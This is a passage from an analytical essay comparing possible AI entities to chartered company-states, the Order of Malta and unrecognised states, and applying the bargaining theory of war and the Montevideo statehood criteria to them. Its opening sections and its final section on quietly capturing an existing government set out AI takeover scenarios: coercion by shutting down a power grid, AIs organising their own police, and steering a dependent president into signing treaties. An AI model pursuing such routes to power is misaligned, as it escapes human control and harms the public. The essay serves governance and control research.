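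Goldstein limits his argument to AIs with roughly human levels of power. An AI far stronger than humanity might not negotiate with people, just as people do not negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill.

Even then, Fearon's formula allows a deal, but humans would get only a small share. Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.99 and a war would cost it only 0.001 of the prize. It would accept no share below 0.989, so humans could keep at most 0.011. If the AI's industry had made the prize 100 times larger, that 0.011 would be worth slightly more than everything in dispute today. But the AI could gain at most 0.011 by making a deal instead of fighting, so it would attack if keeping watch on the humans cost it more than that.

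The bargaining model is most useful while AIs have what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power. Nobody knows how long that period would last. If AIs passed through it in a few months, people would have little time to agree on a deal or verify it.

### Coalitions of humans and AIs

The model also treats each side as a single actor. Fearon does this deliberately, although he thinks conflicts of interest within states are an important cause of war. The simplification may be more misleading for AI, because American and Chinese leaders might disagree about almost everything, and AIs built by different companies could have different goals.

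Divisions among people could make an early attack less likely. In the two-period example, humanity gains 0.5 by removing the AI but loses 0.2 in the war. If humanity consisted of ten equal states and one of them did all the fighting, that state would gain 0.05 and lose 0.2, so each state would prefer to leave the war to another. A leader who could keep the benefits and make others bear the losses would have the opposite incentive and might attack even when peace was better for everyone else.

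Human states might also compete to have AIs as allies. Suppose two rival countries each have 40% of the world's military power and an independent AI has 20%. Any two of them together are stronger than the third. The AI is half as strong as either country, but it would be as useful an ally to each as the other country would be, and each may prefer it to its rival. Neither country would then be eager to destroy it. A war in a world with such alliances would probably have humans and AIs on both sides.

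Goldstein replies that his argument can apply to a single AI, a swarm of identical ones or a union of different ones, as long as they can act together. He imagines AIs first going on strike against their employers, then pooling money for research, and eventually paying for their own police force. This scenario, like the cooperation among OpenAI's agents, suggests that AIs could organise, but not that they would turn against humans in general. An AI that wanted more computing power might get it more easily by helping one country against another.

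He also expects that some conflicts would be civil wars, with AIs fighting the government of a country where they already work. Such wars are especially hard to settle because rebels who make peace usually have to disarm and trust the government, whereas two countries that make peace can each keep their army. Baliga and Sjöström point out that disarming shifts power to the government, so rebels may keep fighting because they expect it to break its promises. An AI that surrendered control of its servers would have even less protection than disarmed rebels, since the government could then delete it.

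## Companies and orders that held sovereign powers

Bodies other than states have kept armies and made treaties. Between about 1600 and 1900, European governments chartered company-states, which governed territory and fought wars to make money. The most powerful was the English East India Company, which began as a group of London merchants and governed two-thirds of the Indian subcontinent by the mid-1850s. The British state later took that power back.

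### From a charter to an army

On 31 December 1600, Elizabeth I gave the merchants of the East India Company a monopoly of English trade from the Cape of Good Hope to the Straits of Magellan. According to the encyclopedia article *English East India Company (EIC)*, the first charter ran for fifteen years, but the company became permanent in 1609. It was a single legal body with "succession", which meant that it would continue as its members died and were replaced. It could make laws and punish offenders as long as its rules did not conflict with English law.

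*The Rise of the Company-State* notes that the company did not yet have the explicit powers of war and diplomacy that its Dutch rival received in 1602. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) traces how later charters gave it more powers. From 1661 it could raise its own forces, choose their commanders and make peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1669 it took over Bombay, which Portugal had given Charles II as part of his wife's dowry, and in 1677 it gained the right to mint money. These powers all had commercial uses, since ships and warehouses needed guards, a port needed courts, and traders needed reliable coins.

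The company was still weak in India. Before 1750 it rarely had more than 1,000 soldiers there, and it formally accepted the Mughal emperor's authority. But answering to both the emperor and the English crown gave it some freedom. The directors told their staff to obtain Mughal trading grants in the company's name, not the English nation's, so that the English government could not claim authority under them. In England the company relied on the king. It won its suit against Thomas Sandys, a merchant planning a voyage without its permission, but the court held that power over the trade belonged to the king, as did power over war and peace.

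Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the East India Company was already a kind of government, with taxes, public health measures and wars, well before it conquered Bengal. He disputes some historians' view that it became a ruler by accident. In 1689 its directors wrote that revenue "must make us a nation in India", which supports Stern's account of their ambitions, but they could not have taken a large province with 1,000 soldiers. Their opportunity came in the eighteenth century, when the Mughal empire was breaking up and Britain and France were fighting each other in India. From the 1740s, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*, the company's few warehouse guards grew into three armies, one each for Bengal, Bombay and Madras.

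### The taxes of Bengal

By the late 1720s, Bengal supplied 70% of the East India Company's trade. In 1756 its ruler, the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook the city for the company in January 1757 and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June. The UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* attributes the victory mainly to the company's soldiers, who kept their gunpowder dry in a rainstorm. Clive had also made a secret deal with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, who held back his troops and became the next nawab.

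In 1764 about 7,000 company soldiers defeated nearly 40,000 at Buxar, including the emperor's forces. Ten months later, on 12 August 1765, the emperor granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. *Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative* notes that the grant called this a "free gift" despite the emperor's defeat.

The grant let the company pay soldiers with taxes and use them to win territory that yielded more taxes. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the company received 5 to 6 million pounds a year, ruled 20 million people and had an army of 50,000. Srivastava puts the number of taxpayers in Bengal at 10 million, which was still twice the population of England. Clive had earlier wanted to keep an Indian nawab as a figurehead, partly because other Europeans might refuse to pay if they had to acknowledge a rival company as the ruler.

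The East India Company's shareholders had no obvious reason to care about the people it taxed. The company kept collecting taxes in Bengal during a famine that began in 1769 and may have killed millions of people.

The East India Company's army reached about 250,000 by the early nineteenth century. A table for 1845 reproduced by The Victorian Web lists 249,399 company troops, of whom 13,715 were European. The company had about 17 Indian soldiers for every European one, so it could rule India only while most of those Indian soldiers obeyed it.

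### How Parliament took control

The East India Company's debts gave Parliament its first opportunity to assert control over it. The company had agreed to pay the government 400,000 pounds a year in return for keeping Bengal's revenue, but wars, corruption and the loss of American tea sales to Dutch smugglers soon left it unable to pay, and in 1772 it needed a loan. Parliament lent it the money through the Regulating Act of 1773 and a related loan act, in exchange for the company recognising the British state's ultimate authority over its Indian territories. Parliament also created the post of governor-general, with a council of four.

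The East India Company's directors said they would rather refuse the loan than accept Parliament's claim that their territory and army belonged to the state. They had friends in Parliament, and the government depended on the company because duties on its imports at one time brought in a tenth of the exchequer's revenue. The prime minister, Lord North, chose not to force a decision about who owned Bengal.

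Distance made the new law hard to enforce. A letter took about five months to reach India, so an official there could wait ten months for an answer from London. Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, could fight a war in that time. In June 1782 Parliament called on the directors to remove him, and in August they agreed. By October he was doing better in a war against the Marathas, a powerful Indian confederacy, and the directors changed their minds.

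Pitt's India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control, six government appointees who supervised the company's policies. The act also forbade schemes of conquest, but Srivastava finds that Hastings continued to wage wars on his own authority. Parliament could punish him only after he came home in 1785. Edmund Burke, who called the company "a state in the disguise of a merchant", led the impeachment. The trial opened in 1788 and lasted seven years, and the House of Lords acquitted Hastings. But later governors knew that Parliament might put them on trial too.

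Srivastava studied the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. She concludes that after the conquest of Bengal, the company came to see its power as a right of its own rather than a privilege from the Crown or Parliament. Part of her evidence is how often the directors discussed their "rights", but any company whose charter was under threat would have done that. Hastings is a clearer example, because he argued that the company's sovereignty over the Indian state of Benares came from Mughal law and custom, not from any act of Parliament.

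After 1784, Parliament weakened the company mainly by renewing its charter for only twenty years at a time. The UK Parliament's *East India Company Act 1793* allowed Parliament to end the trade monopoly after that period by giving three years' notice. According to the UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*, the 1813 charter asserted the Crown's sovereignty over all the company's territories and reduced its monopoly to the China tea trade, which it lost in 1833. After that, the company no longer traded and only governed. Its territory still grew, because governors-general kept conquering Indian states.

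In 1857 many of the Bengal army's Indian soldiers mutinied. They had heard that new rifle cartridges, which they had to bite open, were greased with fat from animals their religions held sacred or forbade. The rising spread to rulers and civilians who resented the company, and British forces suppressed it with great brutality. By then the company held its territories in trust for Queen Victoria "until Parliament should otherwise provide", according to the UK Parliament's *An Act for the better Government of India*. That act, passed in 1858, transferred India and the company's armies to the Crown. Parliament dissolved the company in 1874.

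Parliament never had to defeat the East India Company's 250,000 soldiers. The company's directors, its shareholders and the lenders it needed in a crisis were all in Britain, and most of its British officers hoped to retire there. The Crown also had about 28,000 soldiers in India in 1845, twice the number of European soldiers in the company's army. Even so, 85 years passed between the Regulating Act of 1773 and the takeover in 1858.

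### The Dutch company in Batavia

The Dutch state was more closely involved in its company from the start. In 1602 it merged several competing firms into the Dutch East India Company (VOC). According to *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (Reynders and Gerritsen, 2009), the VOC could make contracts with Asian rulers in the name of the States General, the Dutch national assembly. It could also build forts, appoint governors and judges, and keep armed forces. *The Rise of the Company-State* interprets these powers as including war. The translated clause does not use that word, but another part of the charter sets out how to divide captured enemy ships, so the government clearly expected fighting.

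The charter was also meant to keep the company's officials loyal. Governors, judges and soldiers had to swear an oath to both the state and the company. The States General had to approve senior appointments, and officers could take complaints directly to it. But the state could not use the company's ships, cannon or ammunition without the company's consent.

In 1619 the VOC conquered Jakarta, renamed it Batavia and made it the capital of its Asian operations. A governor-general and his council ran the courts, commanded the forces and dealt with Asian rulers. World History Commons describes dozens of treaties in which the company promised protection and local people promised their spice harvests at a fixed price. The company defended these rights by force. On the Banda Islands, the source of nutmeg, it killed or removed nearly the whole population. By 1650 the company had 150 ships and 15,000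 men.

The oath did little to control officials so far away. One of them wrote that the directors could decide what they liked, but "we do things here as we best understand". The VOC was in decline by the 1720s, and a war with Britain in the 1780s left it deeply in debt. The Dutch government took it over in 1796 and let its charter lapse at the end of 1799, and its territories became Dutch colonies.

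### Why company-states appeared and disappeared

In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman argue that company-states suited governments that were ambitious but weak. England and the Dutch Republic wanted Asian goods, but stronger Catholic powers threatened both countries in Europe. A charter let private investors pay for the ships and forts. Europeans were also used to sharing authority among kings, nobles, cities and the Church, so a company with its own courts and soldiers did not seem as strange as it would now.

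Phillips and Sharman think company-states disappeared because European governments built larger armies and navies of their own and came to believe that only states should wage war. Monopolies also lost support as belief in free trade spread. The English company lost most of its monopoly in 1813, when its army was about as large as it would ever be, so military weakness cannot explain that loss.

Reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, Linda Colley sees a tension between the importance it gives to company-states and its own evidence that many were weak. The Royal African Company lost six of every ten men it sent to West Africa within their first year there, and in 1727 the kingdom of Dahomey drove it out of its fort at Whydah. Germany's New Guinea Company lasted only from 1885 to 1899. People who know only the two great East India companies could easily overestimate how often chartered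 companies with soldiers built empires.

Colley suggests that the Chinese technology company Huawei could be a modern company-state, because a company no longer needs private warships to threaten a state that depends on its technology. Singh and Reuel cite the English company as a precedent for AI developers that rival governments. These comparisons are closer than Harari's between the Dutch company and AI-run firms, because people run Huawei and the AI developers, and a government can arrest their executives.

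### Sovereigns without a country

The Sovereign Order of Malta is a Catholic religious order that grew out of a hospital in medieval Jerusalem. It ruled Rhodes for two centuries and then Malta from 1530 until Napoleon expelled it in 1798. It never recovered the island and has been based in Rome since 1834. Yet it still has diplomatic relations with more than 100 states, issues its own passports and has observer status at the United Nations. Its main work is medical and humanitarian.

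The order has no army to defend its independence, which depends on other governments and on the pope. In December 2016 its head, Matthew Festing, dismissed a senior official. Pope Francis set up an inquiry, which Festing resisted as interference in the order's government. In January 2017 the pope asked Festing to resign, and he did. In 2022 the pope gave the order a new constitution and replaced its government. The order is sovereign in its dealings with states, but the pope can overrule its leaders because they have taken religious vows that include obedience.

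The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, had a similar position between 1870 and 1929. Popes had ruled much of central Italy for centuries, but Italian troops captured Rome, the last of their territory, in September 1870. The next year, an Italian law offered the pope the honours of a sovereign, free contact with foreign governments and an annual payment. Pius IX refused. One problem was that the offer was only an Italian statute, which a later parliament could repeal.

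Other governments continued to send envoys to the popes and signed treaties with them about the position of the Church. In 1885, Germany and Spain asked Leo XIII to mediate their dispute over the Caroline Islands in the Pacific. But the Holy See was easier to exclude without territory, and Italy kept it out of the Hague peace conference of 1899. Italy and the Holy See settled their dispute in 1929 with a treaty that created Vatican City, a state of less than half a square kilometre.

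An AI could not easily follow either example. The order and the Holy See had both ruled territory, and foreign governments had dealt with them for centuries. Many of those governments also had Catholic citizens who cared how their country treated the pope. The examples show that a body can keep its diplomatic standing after it loses its land, but not that a body that never had land could acquire such standing.

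### States and companies as artificial agents

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes compared the state to a machine and called it an "artificial man", with officials as its joints and rewards and punishments as its nerves. In his account, people create the state by authorising a ruler or an assembly to act for them all, so that the decisions of that ruler or assembly count as their own. Hobbes thought a person could also act for a hospital or a bridge, but that the hospital or bridge could not itself give that person authority. He was wary of powerful corporations, which he compared to "worms in the entrails of a natural man".

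The political theorist David Runciman compares AI to states and companies in *The Handover* (2023). He argues that people have lived for centuries with these artificial agents, which they built to do things individuals could not. A state can make a promise that outlasts everyone who signed it. In 2015, for example, the British government finished repaying money it had borrowed in the 1830s to compensate slave owners. Runciman thinks much depends on how states and companies use AI, because they already have inhuman powers and no conscience of their own.

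One objection is that every state and company acts through people. The East India Company could fire a gun or write a letter only if a person did it. On this view, "the company conquered Bengal" is only shorthand for saying that Clive and his soldiers did.

A group can reach a decision that most of its members oppose. Suppose three directors have a rule that the company goes to war only if the war is both affordable and legal.

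| | Affordable? | Legal? | Supports war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on each condition separately and then apply their rule, the company goes to war even though two of the three oppose it. The decision comes from the company's procedure and can't be found by adding up what its members want. This supports Runciman's claim that companies are agents in their own right.

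It does not fully answer the objection, because people still have to carry out the decision. The two directors could resign, leak the plan or refuse to sign the order, and the soldiers could refuse to march. Armies of machines would remove that check, as Davidson and colleagues warn.

### What carries over to an AI

An AI could outlast the people who set it up, as the English company did. The company lasted 274 years because its 24 directors and thousands of employees were all replaceable. But new directors brought new aims, and by 1833 it had abandoned the trade for which it was founded. An AI that ran from the same weights and instructions for a century might still be pursuing its original goal.

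The English state granted the East India Company its first powers because doing so was convenient. A government that let an AI run a port, then guard it and then collect its customs duties would be delegating power in the same way. The company's twenty-year charters are a useful model for limiting such power, because Parliament could change the terms at renewal without proving that the company had done wrong. But an expiry date works only if the state can still manage without whoever holds the power. Britain could replace the company in 1858 partly because it could take over the company's armies and send its own officials. A government that had let an AI replace its staff might be unable to do the same.

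An AI could be hard to control because of its speed, as Hastings was because of his distance from London. If it made one decision a second and an official checked its work once a day, it would make 86,400 decisions between checks. An order to stop could reach the AI much faster than the directors' orders could reach Hastings, but some of the harm might already be done.

The largest difference between the company and an AI is that the company's power depended on people with lives outside it. Parliament could put Hastings on trial because he went home. Clive won Plassey partly because he could offer Mir Jafar a throne. Officers could lose their pensions or reputations, and the mutiny of 1857 began because soldiers put their religious beliefs above their orders. An AI has no home to return to and might not care about money or disgrace, so a state could bribe or threaten only the people the AI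 still needed.

Human officers were responsible for many of the East India Company's crimes. Some enriched themselves at the expense of both Bengal and the company. An AI might have no wish to steal for itself. That could make it a more honest administrator, but it would also make the AI harder to remove. Corruption helped cause the crisis of 1772, which left the directors needing a loan from Parliament, and a company-state that managed its money well might never need one.

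## Whether an AI entity could be recognised as a state

The East India Company held its powers under a charter, and Parliament could end them, whereas a state needs no charter. If an AI entity became a state, other governments would owe it the same legal duties they owe any other state, including the duty not to invade it.

The usual test of statehood comes from the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty among countries in the Americas. Under Article 1, a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Only 16 countries had ratified the treaty by 2016, but lawyers elsewhere use the same criteria.

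The table applies them to a data centre on land that an AI-run company has bought, an existing small state with an AI-run government, and a network of AI agents with no territory.

| | Data centre | Small state | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent population | A few technicians, who are citizens of other countries | Its human citizens | None, unless instances count |
| Defined territory | None of its own | Yes | None |
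| Government | An AI that controls a building, under local law | An AI, probably with human officials who sign its decisions | At most a set of shared rules |
| Relations with other states | Only as a company | Existing treaties and embassies | Only private contracts |

### Land and independence

The data centre has no territory because buying land does not give the buyer sovereignty over it. The seller was a private owner who had no sovereignty to transfer, so the land remains part of the country it is in. A government could give up sovereignty by treaty, as Russia did when it sold Alaska to the United States in 1867, but it would have to want to create a neighbouring state.

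Building a platform at sea would not do much to help an AI entity meet the territory requirement for statehood. In 1978 a court in Cologne held that a state's territory must be a natural part of the earth's surface. The case concerned Sealand, a self-declared principality on a wartime platform off the English coast.

The capacity to deal with other states depends largely on independence. In *Challenges Facing the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, Kumar calls this the most important of the criteria. She notes that every state relies on others for trade and money, and that this does not make a state less independent unless another state gains legal authority over it. A small state run by AI could therefore import all its chips and still be independent. Its independence would be more doubtful if an American company supplied the AI and American law let the US government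 order changes to the AI's instructions.

The ability to sign contracts does not make an AI network a state, since any company can sign them too. Even the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who promotes "network states" that begin online, expects their members to buy land together before they seek diplomatic recognition. The Order of Malta has embassies without a country, but it once ruled Malta.

### Whether AI instances could be a population

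Article 1 does not expressly require the population to be human. Kumar infers that there is no minimum size, because China and Vatican City, which has about 1,000 people, are both recognised as states. A population need not reproduce either, since most citizens of Vatican City hold citizenship because of their jobs. Someone could therefore argue that 10,000 AI instances running permanently in a data centre are its inhabitants.

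Lawyers have always taken "population" to mean people, though. Kumar quotes the jurist Lassa Oppenheim, who described a population as an "aggregate of individuals of both sexes who live together as a community". The convention also guarantees nationals and foreigners the same legal protection, which makes sense only if the inhabitants can hold rights.

Granting AIs legal personhood would not be enough to make them count as a population. Delaware has more registered businesses than people, and nobody counts those businesses as part of its population even though they are legal persons.

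Instances would also have trouble meeting the requirement of permanence. According to Kumar, the International Court of Justice accepted nomadic tribes as a population in its 1975 opinion on Western Sahara because they had rights to the land. Instances would not fail the requirement just because they moved between servers. But nomads remain the same people when they move, while an operator could shut down 10,000 instances on Monday and start a million on Tuesday, so the size of the population would depend on the electricity supply.

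The Cologne court's reasoning about Sealand is slightly more favourable to AIs. The court thought Sealand's citizens did not share a communal life, since they had joined mainly for business and tax reasons. AI instances that worked together and defended the same place might do better on that test. But under present law they would almost certainly not count as a people. States would first have to accept that AIs can have a nationality, and an AI entity could not use its own claim to statehood to prove that they should.

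### Ruling without recognition

Lawyers disagree about what recognition does. Under the declaratory theory, an entity that meets the criteria for statehood is already a state, and recognition merely acknowledges this. Article 3 of the Montevideo Convention follows this theory by making a state's political existence independent of recognition. Under the constitutive theory, an entity becomes a state only when other states recognise it. The same territory can then be a country for one government and a province for another, and nobody has settled how many states must recognise an entity before it becomes a state.

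Somaliland shows why the dispute matters. It declared independence from Somalia in 1991 and has its own currency, passport and army, according to Africanews' *Hundreds celebrate in Somaliland's capital after Trump comments* (2026). No member of the United Nations recognised it for more than 34 years. Israel became the first in December 2025, and its first ambassador had presented his credentials by early November 2026, according to Africanews' *Israel’s first ambassador presents credentials in Somaliland* (2026). No other member had recognised Somaliland by then.

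Donald Trump called Somaliland "a totally different country" from Somalia in October 2026, but this was not recognition. At a Senate hearing on 10 November, his nominee for ambassador to Somalia accepted that Somaliland had governed its territory since 1991. The nominee also said American policy still treated it as part of Somalia, according to allAfrica's *Somalia*. A report to Congress restated that policy later in the month (Garowe Online's *U.S. Reaffirms Recognition of Somalia’s Sovereignty, Including Somaliland* (2026)).

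Somalia had no working national government for most of the 1990s, yet it remained a member of the United Nations throughout.

Somaliland can rule without recognition because its police and tax collectors need only the obedience of people who live there. But it lacks standing abroad, including the UN membership and economic opportunities that The Standard's *Why Israel's recognition of Somaliland is about political alliances, not legal principles* mentions. An unrecognised AI territory would have similar difficulties. English law generally protects a recognised state's central bank reserves from creditors. If the AI territory kept 1 billion dollars in London, a court would probably treat the money as belonging to some person or company and let creditors seize it.

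A few governments might recognise an AI entity to get something from it. Somalia's president has accused Israel of seeking a naval base in Somaliland, and an AI could offer computing power or weapons designs. In 1884 the United States recognised a private body, the International Association of the Congo, as a friendly government. King Leopold II of Belgium controlled the association, and European powers soon recognised it too, partly because each preferred Leopold to its rivals and he promised free trade. But the association claimed a vast territory without consulting its millions of inhabitants, and today the right of peoples to govern themselves would be a strong objection to such a deal.

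### Entities created by force

An AI might take territory by force or coercion. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and set up a nominally independent state there, the United States and most other countries refused to recognise it. Article 11 of the Montevideo Convention bars the parties from recognising gains made by arms or "any other effective coercive measure". Those words could arguably cover an AI that shut down a country's power grid until the government gave it an island.

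The modern duty to withhold recognition is clearest when one state attacks another. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, and when Turkish Cypriots declared a state in the occupied north in 1983, the UN Security Council called on other countries not to recognise it. Only Turkey recognises it. If a state lent drones to an AI and the AI used them to seize a province, other governments would have a similar duty.

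The rule would apply less clearly to an AI that acted alone, because the UN Charter's ban on force is addressed to states. But governments could refuse to recognise the AI on another ground. In 1965 the Security Council told them not to recognise Rhodesia, where a small white minority had declared independence from Britain to keep power over the black majority. An AI that ruled people by force and gave them no say would invite the same response. Recognising it while the original government was still fighting would also wrong that government by interfering in a civil war.

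### The status of armed groups

Under international law, armed groups can hold some statuses short of statehood. In the nineteenth century, rebels who held territory and followed the laws of war could be recognised as belligerents, with some of a state's wartime rights. Britain recognised the Confederacy as a belligerent in 1861, but not as a state. Governments have hardly used the status since.

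Today a rebel group is more likely to be treated as a party to an armed conflict within a state. Courts recognise such a conflict only if the fighting is intense and the armed group is organised. Article 3 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions then obliges each side to treat prisoners and the wounded humanely. It expressly leaves the parties' legal status unchanged, so these duties do not give the rebels a claim to be a government.

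An AI that hired 1,000 soldiers could lead such a group, but it is less clear whether 10,000 drones under its command, with no people, would count as one. The drones might be better organised than most rebels, and the AI could instruct them to spare prisoners. But a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions refers to groups "under responsible command", and courts enforce that responsibility by trying human commanders. The International Criminal Court cannot try a machine. A government might therefore say that it was dealing with stolen or faulty weapons rather than an opponent recognised in law.

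The purpose of the rules is a reason to apply them anyway, because a prisoner needs protection whoever is guarding him. The AI would then have duties but no rights, much like a ship that a court can arrest.

Mahmoudi and Moradinasab (2024), two international lawyers, compare AI to rebel groups that weaken a state from within, and ask readers to imagine an AI holding territory as the Taliban did. They think it may be premature to call AI a subject of international law, meaning an entity with its own international rights or duties. Their comparison helps in thinking about control, but they have no example of an AI that has held territory.

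### International personality short of statehood

An entity can have international rights without being a state. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the United Nations could bring claims for injuries to its staff, because the UN needed this power to do its work. States might give an AI a similarly narrow status, for instance so that it could run a system that monitors compliance with a treaty.

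Talimonchik (2021) argues in *Prospects for the Recognition of the International Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence* that only states can give AI this status, by treaty or by custom (consistent practice that states accept as law). She thinks the closest model is a company. Countries could each give AIs the rights of a company until a custom formed, or reach a common position through international organisations. The American bans on AI personhood make a shared custom less likely, at least for now.

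Ivanova's master's dissertation, *Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence under International Law* (2019), also considers AI as a state. She writes that a state wholly governed by an AI is hard to imagine and may never be realistic, but she expects AI to take over more government services. This gradual change matters more for the small state than for the data centre or the network, because it needs no new legal status.

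### Sensay Island

The best-known attempt at an AI-run country is Sensay Island in the Philippines. Tech.eu's *Can algorithms rule better than humans?* (September 2025) reported that the British startup Sensay had bought the island and that it was "now governed entirely by AI". Its council consists of chatbots modelled on leaders such as Winston Churchill and Nelson Mandela. NDTV calls the island a "sovereign micronation" of 3.4 square kilometres.

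There is little evidence that the AI-governed country Sensay declared on an island in the province of Palawan qualifies as a state. CNN Portugal's *Declarou um novo país governado por IA* (2026) reports that no country recognises it and that its only resident is a groundskeeper called Mike. Sensay's founder, Dan Thomson, said he had a lease and development rights, although a purchase had been announced earlier. He did not respond when CNN asked him to confirm the documents, and the Palawan government did not reply to CNN either. Thomson said about 12,000 people have expressed interest in becoming residents, but there is room for only about 30 villas.

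The project is better described as an advisory chatbot with a claimed lease than as a government. The chatbots can debate and vote on a proposal, but people have to carry out the decision. Thomson admits that it is hard to find someone impartial who will follow every instruction to the letter, according to Știrile ProTV's *O „țară” este guvernată de inteligența artificială*. If Mike ignored the council, it would have no police to enforce its decisions.

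### Tuvalu and states that lose their land

The criteria are much less strict for states that already exist. Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 10,000 people, could lose most of its land to the sea. Its 2023 constitution declares that the state will continue permanently even if climate change or another cause destroys its physical territory. That declaration does not bind other countries, but Australia accepted the same principle in a treaty that took effect in 2024.

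The International Court of Justice partly agreed in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. It said that once a state exists, the disappearance of one of its constituent elements "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood". The opinion is not binding, and "not necessarily" leaves room for exceptions. The court also addressed the loss of only one element, so it did not settle whether Tuvalu would remain a state if its people scattered after its land had gone.

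Suppose they did, and an AI on rented servers in Sydney issued Tuvalu's fishing licences and paid the income to its citizens. In practice this would look much like the network without territory, but many governments would probably still treat Tuvalu as a state because it had once had land and a community, and because its citizens still existed. The network could do all the same work as the AI without gaining Tuvalu's standing.

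### Capturing an existing government

Taking over an existing state would therefore be a better way for an AI to gain a state's powers than founding a new one. The state would keep its people, territory, treaties and seat at the United Nations, because a change of government does not end a state. Kumar notes that Lebanon and Sudan remained states even when civil war left them without effective governments.

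Foreign countries might still refuse to recognise the new government. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, but no country formally recognised them as Afghanistan's government until Russia did in July 2025. In 2021 Britain's Supreme Court held that British courts had to accept Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's president because the British government did, although Nicolás Maduro controlled the country. The ruling affected who could claim nearly $2 billion of Venezuelan gold held at the Bank of England. An AI that openly overthrew a government could lose access to the state's assets abroad in the same way.

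A quiet takeover would avoid this. An elected president who had come to depend on an AI's advice might sign any treaty it wrote. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state can sign for a country without further proof of authority, so other governments would check only that she held the office and would not check who had written the treaty.

With her signature, the AI could get the state to grant it legal personhood, buy weapons from suppliers that would refuse a private customer, and invite an ally's troops to protect its data centres. A foreign power that bombed those data centres would be attacking a member of the United Nations, and would need to justify the attack as self-defence or get the Security Council's authorisation.

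She might also still be in charge. Outsiders would have little evidence either way while she and the AI agreed, as with an owner whose company an AI runs, and international law has no test for which of them is in charge.
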